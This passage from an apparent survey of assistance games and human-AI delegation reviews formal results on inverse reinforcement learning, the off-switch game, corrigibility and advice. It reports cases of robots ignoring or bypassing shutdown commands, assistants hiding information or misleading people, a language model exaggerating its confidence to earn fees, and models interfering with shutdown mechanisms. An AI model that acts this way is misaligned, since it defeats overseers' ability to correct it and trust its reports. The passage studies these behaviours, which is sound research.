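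One reason is that many people in the teaching group did not behave like the model's teachers. The pedagogic model fit their behaviour better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap between the results with simulated and real people. Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring the goals behind them.

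Lazarski and Fisac reply that reading moves as signals makes the robot more responsive to the person, whether or not the model of the person is accurate. This is compatible with the proof, because their claim is about the person's control over the result and the proof is about average performance. The literal robot in the table satisfies 80 per cent of people but gives the other 20 per cent no way to get what they want. The robot that reads moves as signals lets anyone get either shape, provided they know that a side block means the low one. This is a good argument for reading moves as signals when people can learn the convention, but a weak one when they are new to the robot.

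### Inferring which options were closed

An algorithm can try to infer which options the person did not have, instead of fixing the choice set in advance. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward and a broad model of what the person could do, then search for constraints, meaning states, actions or features of the environment that were forbidden or impossible.

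Their method uses the denominator of the choice formula, which sums over all possible paths. A constraint removes whole paths from this sum, which makes the remaining paths more probable. The best constraint removes the paths with the most total probability under the model, without ruling out any path that people actually took. Suppose a short route to the sink is one unit better than a long one, but the owner takes the long route ten times in a row. With β at 1, the probability of this is about two in a million if both routes are open, and 1 if the short route is blocked.

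Taken to its extreme, this method would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the match with the demonstrations. In a simulated grid, the method failed to detect that one diagonal move was forbidden, because the model predicted that people would almost never use it. A disconnected off switch would be hard to detect for the same reason if people rarely needed to press it.

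They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three open squares as blocked. The method infers only constraints that every demonstration respects, so if one person stepped over the edge of the obstacle, it would not mark that square.

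The method needs a known reward because avoidance can have two explanations. The owner may take the long route to the sink because a cupboard blocks the short one, or because they dislike walking past the dog. A large enough penalty on the short route predicts the ten long walks almost as well as a blockage does. A helpful robot should move the cupboard in the first case and leave everything where it is in the second.

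Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that methods in this field usually assume a known reward because different combinations of reward and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption in its problem definition. This is a serious restriction for assistance algorithms, which usually have to learn the reward.

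Knowing the constraint does not fully solve the problem either. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which the person may use at most three quarters of the time. Once the person reaches that limit, the algorithm can raise its estimate of the action's reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. The demonstrations show that the person likes the action enough to reach the limit, but not how much more they would use it if they could. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that even without constraints, behaviour is compatible with many rewards, including one that values everything equally.

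Some methods try to infer a person's goal without identifying every option that was unavailable to them. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only some axes at a time. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can wrongly infer that the person prefers the resulting slow, jerky path. Their method ignores the person's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal, so the robot can find its own path. A real arm completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds when it imitated the person. This works if only the destination matters. If the person moved slowly because the object was fragile, the method would discard that information along with the effects of the joystick's limits.

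More varied demonstrations can also help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses new starting points and goals whose demonstrations will reveal as much as possible about unknown constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from people with different aims to infer the constraints they share and the preferences that differ between them. If everyone in a household takes the long way to the sink, whatever they are doing there, a blocked route becomes a more likely explanation, though they might instead all dislike walking past the dog.

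## Formal results on switching the system off and on what the person sees

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, shut itself down, or wait for the person to permit the plan or switch the robot off. The plan has the same value whether or not the robot waits for permission, and being off is always worth zero. Both players want what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the plan is.

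Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 2 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Shut down | | 0 |
| Wait, if the person can permit the plan or switch the robot off | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |
| Wait, if the person can only permit the plan | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.8 |

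The person's off action prevents an average loss of 0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the value of waiting. The robot therefore waits as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.4. If the designer leaves the off action out of the model, waiting is worth the same as acting, and any loss from delay makes the robot act at once, even if the real switch works.

Leaving the switch out is a milder error than treating presses as random. If the person allowed 70 per cent of plans regardless of merit, as in the earlier example, waiting would be worth only 0.56 here, and the robot would give up some value to avoid the switch.

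Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. Even a very confident robot gains by waiting, but the gain may be tiny. If the plan has a 1 per cent chance of losing one unit, waiting gains 0.01 units on average, so a delay that loses more than this outweighs the benefit. A robot that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting.

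### When the person makes mistakes

Waiting is worth less if the person sometimes decides wrongly. If the person errs at the same rate e for good and bad plans, waiting in this example is worth 1.2 − 1.6e. The robot acts at once if it expects the person to get more than one in four decisions wrong.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's choice depends on five numbers. These are the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. The value of waiting is

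P(good) × P(permit | good) × average value if good + P(bad) × P(permit | bad) × average value if bad

Under the formula, if the person never permits a bad plan but stops more than a third of the good ones, the robot in the example does better by acting at once. If the person never stops a good plan but permits some bad ones, waiting is still better than acting at once, unless the person permits everything. In that case, the robot's calculation is the same as if the person had no off action. So when a plan looks good on average, such a robot has a reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor but not a lax one.

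In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the Boltzmann rule predicts. In the example, waiting is worth about 0.95 with a rationality parameter of 1, so the robot still waits, but only about 0.73 with a parameter of 0.5, so the robot acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve. Wängberg and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic, and their formula needs neither.

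A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain about what the person wants, but the robot would then help less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. They also note that in this game the robot learns about the person's wishes only from whether the person presses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to shut down.

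### When the robot misreads a command to stop

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that robots in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) can lose this property through a programming error, even if they understand the command "shut down".

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows the true value and recommends an action at each step, but the robot decides. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot treat the −50 as +54, so it always takes the risky action. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 from these cases alone. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose overall, whatever they recommend.

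Letting the person order a shutdown halfway through doesn't help. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 under every preference the person might have, so it concludes that the order cannot be good advice. Its model allows a chance of less than 1 per cent that the person chooses at random, and the robot attributes the order to a random choice. Carey explains that earlier theorems on obedience do not cover this case because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the person's preferences.

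Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway, which yields 0.9 on average. But if a detour bypasses the point where the command works, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so the person gains nothing. A shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if the detour reduces the robot's reward, but fails if the detour increases it even slightly.

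Another of Carey's examples shows how a faulty list of actions can defeat a test proposed by Smitha Milli's group. In the test, a robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are good, the robot starts making its own decisions. Suppose the model treats "shut down" and some harmful action as the same action. The person repeatedly orders a shutdown, the robot predicts each order perfectly, and the trial ends with the robot performing the harmful action. The test cannot detect the error because the robot uses the same faulty list to describe the orders and to predict them.

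*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that this kind of deference depends on uncertainty. Milli's group had shown that a robot with correct beliefs helps the person, on average, when it departs from their orders. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when the robot's beliefs are wrong, and would prefer a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt still knew of no algorithm that gave a system a reason to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

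Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post, keeps the robot's reward function correct but changes the off-switch game's assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two plans, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the bad plan, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the plan is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other plan might be good. It therefore ignores the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other plan in the next one.

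Adding a third human reply, "wait", makes the robot comply with "off". The robot interprets "off" by comparing it with the other available replies. A person who knew of a better plan would have said "wait", so "off" now implies that no remaining plan is worth trying. This inference requires the person to know about the other plans. If a designer adds "wait" to the model but not to the remote control, a person who only wants to reject one plan has to say "off", and the robot shuts down for good, which would be inconvenient but safer than ignoring the command.

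Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when judging long plans, which gives the robot more reason to override them. Asking about one small step at a time makes each decision easier, but longer tasks then require more questions. If questions take up the person's time, the best robot will skip some. In the post's examples, robots that disobey usually pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan.

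One commenter replied that a wrong model of the person matters more than the person's mistakes, since a robot can still learn from someone if it knows exactly how they err. The commenter also doubted that small steps are always safe to approve, because nobody can judge what a computer is doing by approving each bit it sends over the internet. Freedman shared both concerns and added that researchers have no general way to choose the size of an action. "Make paperclips" is a single action in the original CIRL paper, but a designer could equally have chosen "build a paperclip factory" or "bend this piece of wire".

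Gleave's example of a wrong model was a robot that is certain someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the robot may infer that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes. But Gleave also did not want an assistant that asks for approval before every minor action.

Other researchers have changed what the person can communicate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' analysis never learns the person's preferences, and lets the person send those preferences as messages. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the message and lets the robot block it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person can override the robot only after it asks. If the robot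 acts without asking, it does not learn whether the person was willing to step in.

### When the person and the robot see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world, and each player receives an observation that may reveal part of it. The robot then acts, shuts down or waits. If it waits, the person says "on" or "off". Both players still want the same outcome, and the person is still perfectly rational.

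In one example, a person wants to delete some files on a computer running version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has code that works on only one version. The person knows the version, the robot knows which kind of code it has, and the four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has these values:

| What the person sees | Robot has code for 1.0 | Robot has code for 2.0 |
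|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person says "off" in the first case and "on" in the second, for an overall average of 1. If the robot instead runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well, so the best robot sometimes runs the code without asking, even though the person is rational and shares its goal.

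The example depends on how little the players can say. The person can answer "on" or "off" but cannot say "I have version 1.0". If either player could report what they see, the average payoff would rise to 2, the highest possible. If the person can report the version, the robot can make every decision itself, and if the robot can report the code, it can leave every decision to the person. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general when one player can tell the other everything they have observed. Adding speech to the human action space can therefore raise the average payoff while removing the robot's reason to wait.

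If one player's observations add nothing to what the other knows, the better-informed player can make all the decisions, even without messages. In less extreme cases, more information never lowers the best possible payoff, but it can make the robot wait either more or less.

Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file example that has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the best robot always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the full version number, the robot runs one kind of code without asking and waits with the other, and the payoff rises to 4/3. By waiting with only one kind of code, the robot tells the person which kind it has. The person can use this hint on version 1.1 only if they can distinguish it from version 1.0.

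Giving the robot less information can also make it wait less. In another example, a robot can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps novice programmers but can harm experts' work. If the robot can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because it would miss too many useful repairs by waiting.

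Limited messages can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the robot makes one of three observations, two of them rare. With no messages, the robot always waits. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which rare observation it made and act alone after the common one. If each rare observation has a 1 per cent chance, it then waits only 2 per cent of the time. With three messages, it can report any of the three observations and always wait again.

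The published payoffs produce a tie in the two-message case, because the robot does equally well if it always waits and uses one message for two observations. Reducing the two smallest losses in the game by a quarter breaks the tie, so the general result still holds.

Changing what each player sees can have these surprising effects even if the person does not treat the robot's decision to wait as a hint. In that case, however, extra information can also make the outcome worse.

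Garber and colleagues do not conclude that bypassing the person is acceptable whenever it raises the payoff, since a payoff function may leave out things the person cares about. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi responds by ranking the robot's aims, with separate terms for deferring to the person, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that a robot designed this way is corrigible in the single-round game with partial views. In the two-version file example, always waiting lowers the average payoff by 0.75 if the robot cannot say which code it has, but does not lower it if the robot can.

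### When an assistant gains by hiding something

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever interfere with what the person sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. In one example, it installs software with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, the person does best by not running it, for a value of zero. A success or failure message raises the expected value to 0.5, so the assistant turns reporting on. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person does not, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

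An assistant can have a reason to hide information when it has observed something the person has not. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, which runs programs on graphics processors. Only the assistant has observed which versions are compatible with the person's other software, and it cannot send the person a message. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person can safely choose any that remain. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it does not need to hide anything.

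A person who knows this strategy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish individual acts of interference from a strategy that reduces information overall, and prove that such a strategy is never necessary when both players choose the best strategies. They avoid calling the individual acts deception because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who does not know it may think that the missing versions do not exist.

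An assistant may also hide something to find out what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers designed for ordinary processing, but the assistant needs to know whether the person would prefer one with a graphics processor for later jobs. If the person picks the better computer each time, the assistant can learn this by making one look like a graphics machine. The person and the assistant could instead agree on a code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "graphics", which would reveal the preference without misleading the person, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible.

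Letting both players send messages removes the need for either the false description or the code. If the model leaves out speech, misleading the person can be the system's best way to learn what they want. This is a strong argument for including speech in the assumed human action space, provided that people can use it.

Messages do not solve the problem when the incentive comes from the person's mistakes. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two settings for a computer command. One setting is better by either 1 or 7 units, with equal probability. The full manual page gives the exact difference, while a summary only identifies the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. With a rationality parameter of 1, the Boltzmann rule gives an expected payoff of about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full page, so the assistant shows the summary.

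In this example, the assistant prefers the summary only if the rationality parameter is above about 0.77. A perfectly rational person would do equally well with the summary or the full manual page. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the calculation relies on a different effect of the Boltzmann rule, which is that people become careless when they learn from the full page that little is at stake. Evidence that people misread long pages would not show that this effect is real.

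Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing between products that the person and the assistant each knew different things about. The assistant could pass on what it knew by hiding products, but this also hid information that only the person had. The assistant's incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had.

### When the record leaves out what the person saw

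A model can also be wrong about what the person saw when they acted. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. In the off-switch example at the start of this section, a robot that expected this error rate would gain nothing by waiting for the person.

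Benac and colleagues measure how much missing information would be needed to make the decisions look correct. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded actions. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments, made separately for each patient or journey, that would explain the remaining actions. Larger adjustments suggest that more relevant information is missing, but the method does not recover that information.

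In simulated journeys where a hidden fact determined whether to turn left or right, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9 per cent of actions near the fork, and the new method predicted 99.6 per cent. The average adjustment was 1.2 in these journeys, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate fact. The adjustment therefore rose with the amount of missing information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

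Benac and colleagues also used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The average adjustment was 13.66 when the algorithm was given only the time, 13.56 when it was also given features that barely helped predict treatment, and 5.63 when it was given the full records. With the full records, the share of treatment decisions matched rose from 63 to 89 per cent. Some improvement is unsurprising because the method adds adjustments for each hospital stay. The fall in the average adjustment is better evidence that the method measures relevant missing information.

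The method assumes that the doctors acted almost optimally. If some of them made real mistakes, had different goals or could not get a drug, the algorithm may attribute the resulting decisions to missing observations. An assistant that used this measure to decide when to trust a doctor would still need other evidence of the doctor's judgement.

### What the proofs leave open

Most of these theorems describe the best strategies for two players who both know the rules of the game. Even in the single-round game with partial views, finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical systems therefore have to approximate, and an approximate strategy might not wait or reveal information even where the best strategy provably does.

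Many real assistants do not explicitly solve a game of this kind. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises tests in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The off-switch game offers several possible explanations, such as the model ignoring the person's ability to intervene or misreading the command, but the behaviour alone does not show whether any of them applies.

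The proofs also do not establish how people use the actions a designer gives them. The robot in the off-switch game waits because a press gives it information about the plan. But someone might press the switch for a reason unrelated to the plan, such as a ringing phone, or not press it because they have forgotten where it is. Researchers can learn how often this happens only by observing people.

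## Formal results on delegation and ignored advice

People can switch a helper off, decide not to use it for a particular job, or ignore its recommendation. When a model includes these choices, the helper that performs best alone may not be the best one to build, because a helper's mistakes matter only where someone relies on it.

Suppose a person deals with two equally common types of case, A and B, and a designer can build one of two helpers.

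| | Errors on A | Errors on B | Overall, handling everything | Overall, if the person delegates only where the helper is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 40% | 25% | |
| Helper 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Helper 2 | 35% | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |

Helper 1 is better if the helper handles every case. But a person who can choose keeps the A cases and hands over the B cases, so helper 2's mistakes on A do no harm. A designer builds the wrong helper by leaving this choice out of the model when the person has it, or by including it when the person doesn't, perhaps because an employer sends every case to the machine.

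The person must also be able to tell A from B. If they confuse the two in a tenth of cases, the error rate with helper 2 rises from 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. If they confuse them in a quarter of cases, it reaches 15 per cent, the same as if helper 1 handled everything.

### Designing a helper for the cases people hand over

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies machines that act without anyone reviewing their choices. In this paper, delegation is the person's decision to hand over a case, whereas Gori and colleagues measure it by who made each change.

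In the model, yes-or-no features describe each situation. The person can observe some of them and the machine can observe others, possibly with some overlap. Situations that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must make the same decision about all of them. For example, someone using a shopping agent knows how urgently they need an item but not how its price compares with the market. The correct action is a number, such as the most they should pay, and the loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the correct one. The person delegates to the machine in each category where its average loss is lower than their own.

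The paper's worked example has 16 equally likely situations, and the table gives the correct action in each. The person sees only the row, and the machine sees only the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The machine that does best alone chooses the average of each column. The person then keeps row 3, where they are always right, and hands the other rows to the machine, for an average loss of 54.5. But the 40s in row 3 have shifted the machine's choices away from the correct actions in the rows it handles. If the designer leaves row 3 out of the averages, the team's loss falls to about 5.3. The redesigned machine would do worse than the original if it worked alone, with a loss of about 268 instead of 202.

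Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. In a smaller example, the correct actions are 0 and 1 in one row and 0 and N in the other. The best delegate specialises in the row with N and leaves the other to the person, so the team's loss is 1/8 whatever the value of N. If the machine is instead designed to work alone, the loss grows roughly with the square of N and is about 613 when N is 100.

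The designer must therefore choose which categories the machine should handle. Greenwood and colleagues prove that if the designer finds the best set of categories and optimises the machine for it, the person will hand over exactly those categories. Categories where the correct action varies little are good ones to leave to the person.

Finding the best set is NP-hard in general. A person who sees five yes-or-no features has 32 categories, which gives about 4.3 billion possible sets. The problem is easier in some cases, such as when the person or the machine has only a few features that the other can't see. It is also easier when the correct action is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on what the person sees and one that depends on what the machine sees. In the simplest version of this case, the designer can sort the person's categories by how much each adds to the sum and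 consider only unbroken runs in the sorted list.

Assistance games have a similar computational limit. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees the person's action but not their current preference. Their efficient learning methods approach at least 63 per cent of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false.

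A designer could instead release a general-purpose machine, see where people use it, optimise it for those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always settles on a design, but not always the best one. In one example, it ends with a machine that people use in two categories, while the best machine handles a different category and takes nearly opposite actions. In simulations where the correct action was a weighted sum of independent features, the process came close to the best performance as the number of features grew.

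Maximising use is a different goal from improving the team's results. In the example with types A and B, a helper that erred on 9 per cent of A and 39 per cent of B would be slightly better than the person at both, so the person would hand over everything. The error rate would then be 24 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for helper 2. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the most widely used helper can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

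### Advice that people follow only sometimes

A person advised by a machine can decide at each step whether to follow its recommendation. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) assumes that people follow each recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise do what they usually do. The model treats refusals as random, so a refusal gives the adviser no information.

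As an illustration, suppose a kitchen assistant can recommend two ways to deal with a dripping tap. One plan is to take the tap apart and then fit a new washer. It is worth 10 if the owner follows both steps and −10 if they follow only the first, since that leaves the tap in pieces. The other plan is simply to tighten the tap, which is worth 4. Doing nothing is worth zero, and so is skipping the first step of the longer plan. If the owner always follows advice, the two-step plan is better. If they follow each step with probability 0.6, the expected values are:

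- Two steps: 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2
- One step: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

The two-step plan is better only if compliance is above 70 per cent. Below 50 per cent, it is worse than giving no advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any compliance level strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, advice designed for full compliance can leave a person worse off than their old habit by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof uses a five-state example, in which one state could represent a new treatment that a doctor rarely prescribes. The treatment brings a small immediate benefit, but the doctor's usual next step after it leads to a permanently bad outcome. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the doctor's old routine is worth 0.5. The recommended plan is worth 0.55 if the doctor always follows it, but 0.275 if they follow each step half the time. The plan is worse than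 the old routine at any compliance level below 95 per cent, and the possible loss grows without limit as the future counts for more.

Taking compliance into account is computationally easy, unlike finding the best delegate. The planner replaces the result of each recommendation with a weighted average of the results of following it and of reverting to habit, then solves an ordinary planning problem. The resulting advice is never worse on average than the old habit, and higher compliance never reduces its value. If the designer knows only a range for compliance, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. For a kitchen owner whose compliance is somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent, the assistant would plan for 60 per cent and recommend tightening the tap.

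Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated how much value is lost by ignoring compliance in two simulated problems. In one, an operator decides whether to repair a machine as it wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose based on how ill a patient is. The losses in the table are percentages of the value of the best advice at the same compliance level.

| Problem | Person's habit | Largest loss from assuming full compliance | Compliance above which there is no loss |
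|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | Always wait | 13.34% | 88% |
| Treatment | Always a low dose | 6.52% | 82% |
| Treatment | Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 51% |
| Treatment | Always a high dose | About 0% | 20% |

A designer therefore needs to know both how often people ignore advice and what they do instead. When the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it broke, the largest loss in the repair problem fell to 4.01 per cent. Compliance doesn't affect the best advice if each decision has only an immediate effect, as with unrelated patients who each need one decision.

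In practice, people often override recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71 per cent of the time, reducing profitability by 5.77 per cent. They also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where changing the box-size recommendations that workers were likely to override reduced packing time by 4.5 per cent.

One weakness of the basic model is that it treats compliance at each step as independent. If 60 per cent of owners follow the whole plan for the tap and the rest ignore it completely, the two-step plan is worth 6 on average, and the best advice changes again. The average compliance rate is the same as in the independent case, so a designer also needs to know whether people tend to stop halfway.

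*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of saying nothing and provides algorithms that learn when advice is worth giving to a person with a particular compliance level.

### When people misjudge what to delegate

The results of Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know, for each category, whether they or the machine will do better. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people form such beliefs. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a scripted AI whose accuracy varied by task. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end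 of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. These beliefs strongly influenced whether participants accepted the AI's output, so someone impressed by helper 2's work on B might hand over A as well.

People with correct beliefs may also not delegate as the model assumes, because doing the work themselves takes effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. By default, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. With these settings, a worker who cannot spot the AI's mistakes does the task if the effort penalty is 1.3 units, but delegates if it is 1.5. This small increase reduces the task's value to the employer from about 7.1 to 4.9. A worker with the lower penalty would also switch to delegating if they thought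 the AI succeeded 66 per cent of the time instead of 65. Huang and colleagues find that such abrupt changes persist when they extend the model to include mistaken beliefs about the AI.

If people hand over everything to save effort, helper 1 is again better than helper 2. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) finds that such excessive delegation increases when an AI's reliability varies more from task to task. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people delegate to avoid the effort of understanding a problem, and mistaken beliefs about how the AI will choose distort their decisions.

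Some people delegate too little because they want to stay in control. In the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44 per cent of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19 per cent preferred one that acted for them, although the latter produced the largest gains. Greenwood and colleagues suggest modelling this reluctance by assuming that people delegate only when the machine outperforms them by some margin, but their results may not hold under that assumption.

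A helper can also mislead people about when to use it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI that reports high or low confidence before each task and earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it. The AI may be honest or may only want the fees, and the user finds out whether it can do a task only by delegating that task. Arghal and colleagues prove that in the two-round game, honest reporting is not a stable strategy for a fee-seeking AI. If users believed every report, they would blame failures on bad luck, so the AI could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

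They also gave a language model the fee-seeking role and told it how likely it really was to succeed. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Most of the loss remains even if users understand how the AI reports, because its reports no longer contain the information they need. These results don't apply to an assistance game, where the machine has no fee to earn.

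### When compliance changes with experience

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models compliance as depending on past advice. A simulated system recommends breaks to a construction worker, and trust is the probability that the worker takes a recommended break. Breaks improve health but reduce output. Trust rises if the system recommends a break and the worker's health is then poor, or if it recommends none and their health is then good. Otherwise, trust falls.

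This rule can penalise advice that works. Suppose a worker's health is 20 per cent below normal, the point at which they consider it poor. With the paper's settings, taking the advised break reduces the gap to 14 per cent, so the worker decides the advice was unnecessary and trusts the system less. If they ignore the advice, the gap grows to 24 per cent and their trust rises. Some people may react this way, but the paper presents no measurements of workers' trust to support the rule.

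Mollabagher and colleagues compared a short-sighted planner, which looks two steps ahead, with one that learned from longer simulated episodes. For some workers, the short-sighted planner gave no advice at first, because a break would reduce output by more than it was worth in health. Those workers' trust and health fell until the planner had to start recommending breaks. The planner that learned from longer episodes recommended breaks from the start and gradually built trust, sometimes after an initial drop. It often did better overall, but the short-sighted planner was competitive and sometimes won. In the tap example, if an easy tip raised the owner's compliance from 60 to 80 per cent, the assistant could then recommend the two-step plan, which would be worth 4.8, compared with 3.2 for tightening.

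Grand-Clément and Pauphilet doubt that planners can handle this kind of feedback in complex problems, and warn that a wrong theory of why people ignore advice could produce bad recommendations. They suggest estimating compliance from past behaviour instead. This works only when the advice differs from what the person would have done anyway. If the owner always tightens a dripping tap, the assistant learns nothing about compliance by recommending that they tighten it.

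## Formal results on empowerment and the actions it counts

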